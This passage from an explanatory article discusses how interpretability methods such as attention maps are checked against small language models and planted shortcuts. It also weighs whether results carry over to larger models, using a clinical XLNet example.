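A second test used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" starts with "Does". A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would start with "Doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. The team looked for attention heads in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

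Of the 79 models, 59 had such heads, and 76% of those 59 mostly followed the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. The reported precision and recall imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, which means that having such a head is only a modest guide to whether a model follows the rule. Replacing the head's attention with a uniform or average pattern changed behaviour by less than one percentage point. In this case, the attention pattern was a sign of the rule but had no detectable role in carrying it out.

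Doctors can use some symptoms to predict a disease that the symptoms don't cause, but only because they have seen many patients. Similarly, Li and colleagues needed many models with known behaviour to establish the link, and a hospital with a single trained model doesn't have them.

### From small models to large ones

Supporters of these tests see them as a minimum requirement. If a method can't find a clue that a small model must use, there is little reason to trust it on a model that may use thousands. Small models can also suggest hypotheses about larger ones. Saparov and colleagues propose that larger models may use path merging when they reason, with the vector for each fact storing what else can be proved from it. They suggest that researchers could test this separately.

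The opposing view is that small models are easy to explain for reasons that disappear with size. Attention in the two-dimensional model was easy to interpret because the model had only one head in one layer. Mahajne and Moldwin warn that two dimensions are too few for more complex rules and that interactions between several layers are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models. Their approach would also take a lot of computing time on larger models, because it requires training many versions of the same model. The bracket models took only about 25 hours in total on an H100 processor, but the largest had just 153,000 parameters.

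The method of Saparov and colleagues has a similar problem. A 128-token input to their six-layer model produces 98,304 attention weights. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the input length and in proportion to the number of input features tested.

Planted shortcuts work in larger models, but they are simpler than most real clues. They determine the label completely, whereas a patient's age only shifts the risk and overlaps with many other facts in the record. A method's success or failure on one architecture also may not carry over to another, even between models of similar size. Gradient length found nearly every planted token in BERT but often missed them in an LSTM.

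The most relevant test therefore uses the same kind of model and data. For the heart patients, Antikainen and colleagues could insert one of two invented event codes into each copy of a real record, use the code to decide whether that copy is labelled as a death within six months, and retrain XLNet. If the attention map around the classification token did not highlight the code, there would be little reason to trust the map of the 83-year-old. If it did, the result would support using such maps to find single decisive events. It would be weaker evidence that the maps are reliable for age, which appears in every event and may affect the risk mainly in combination with other conditions.
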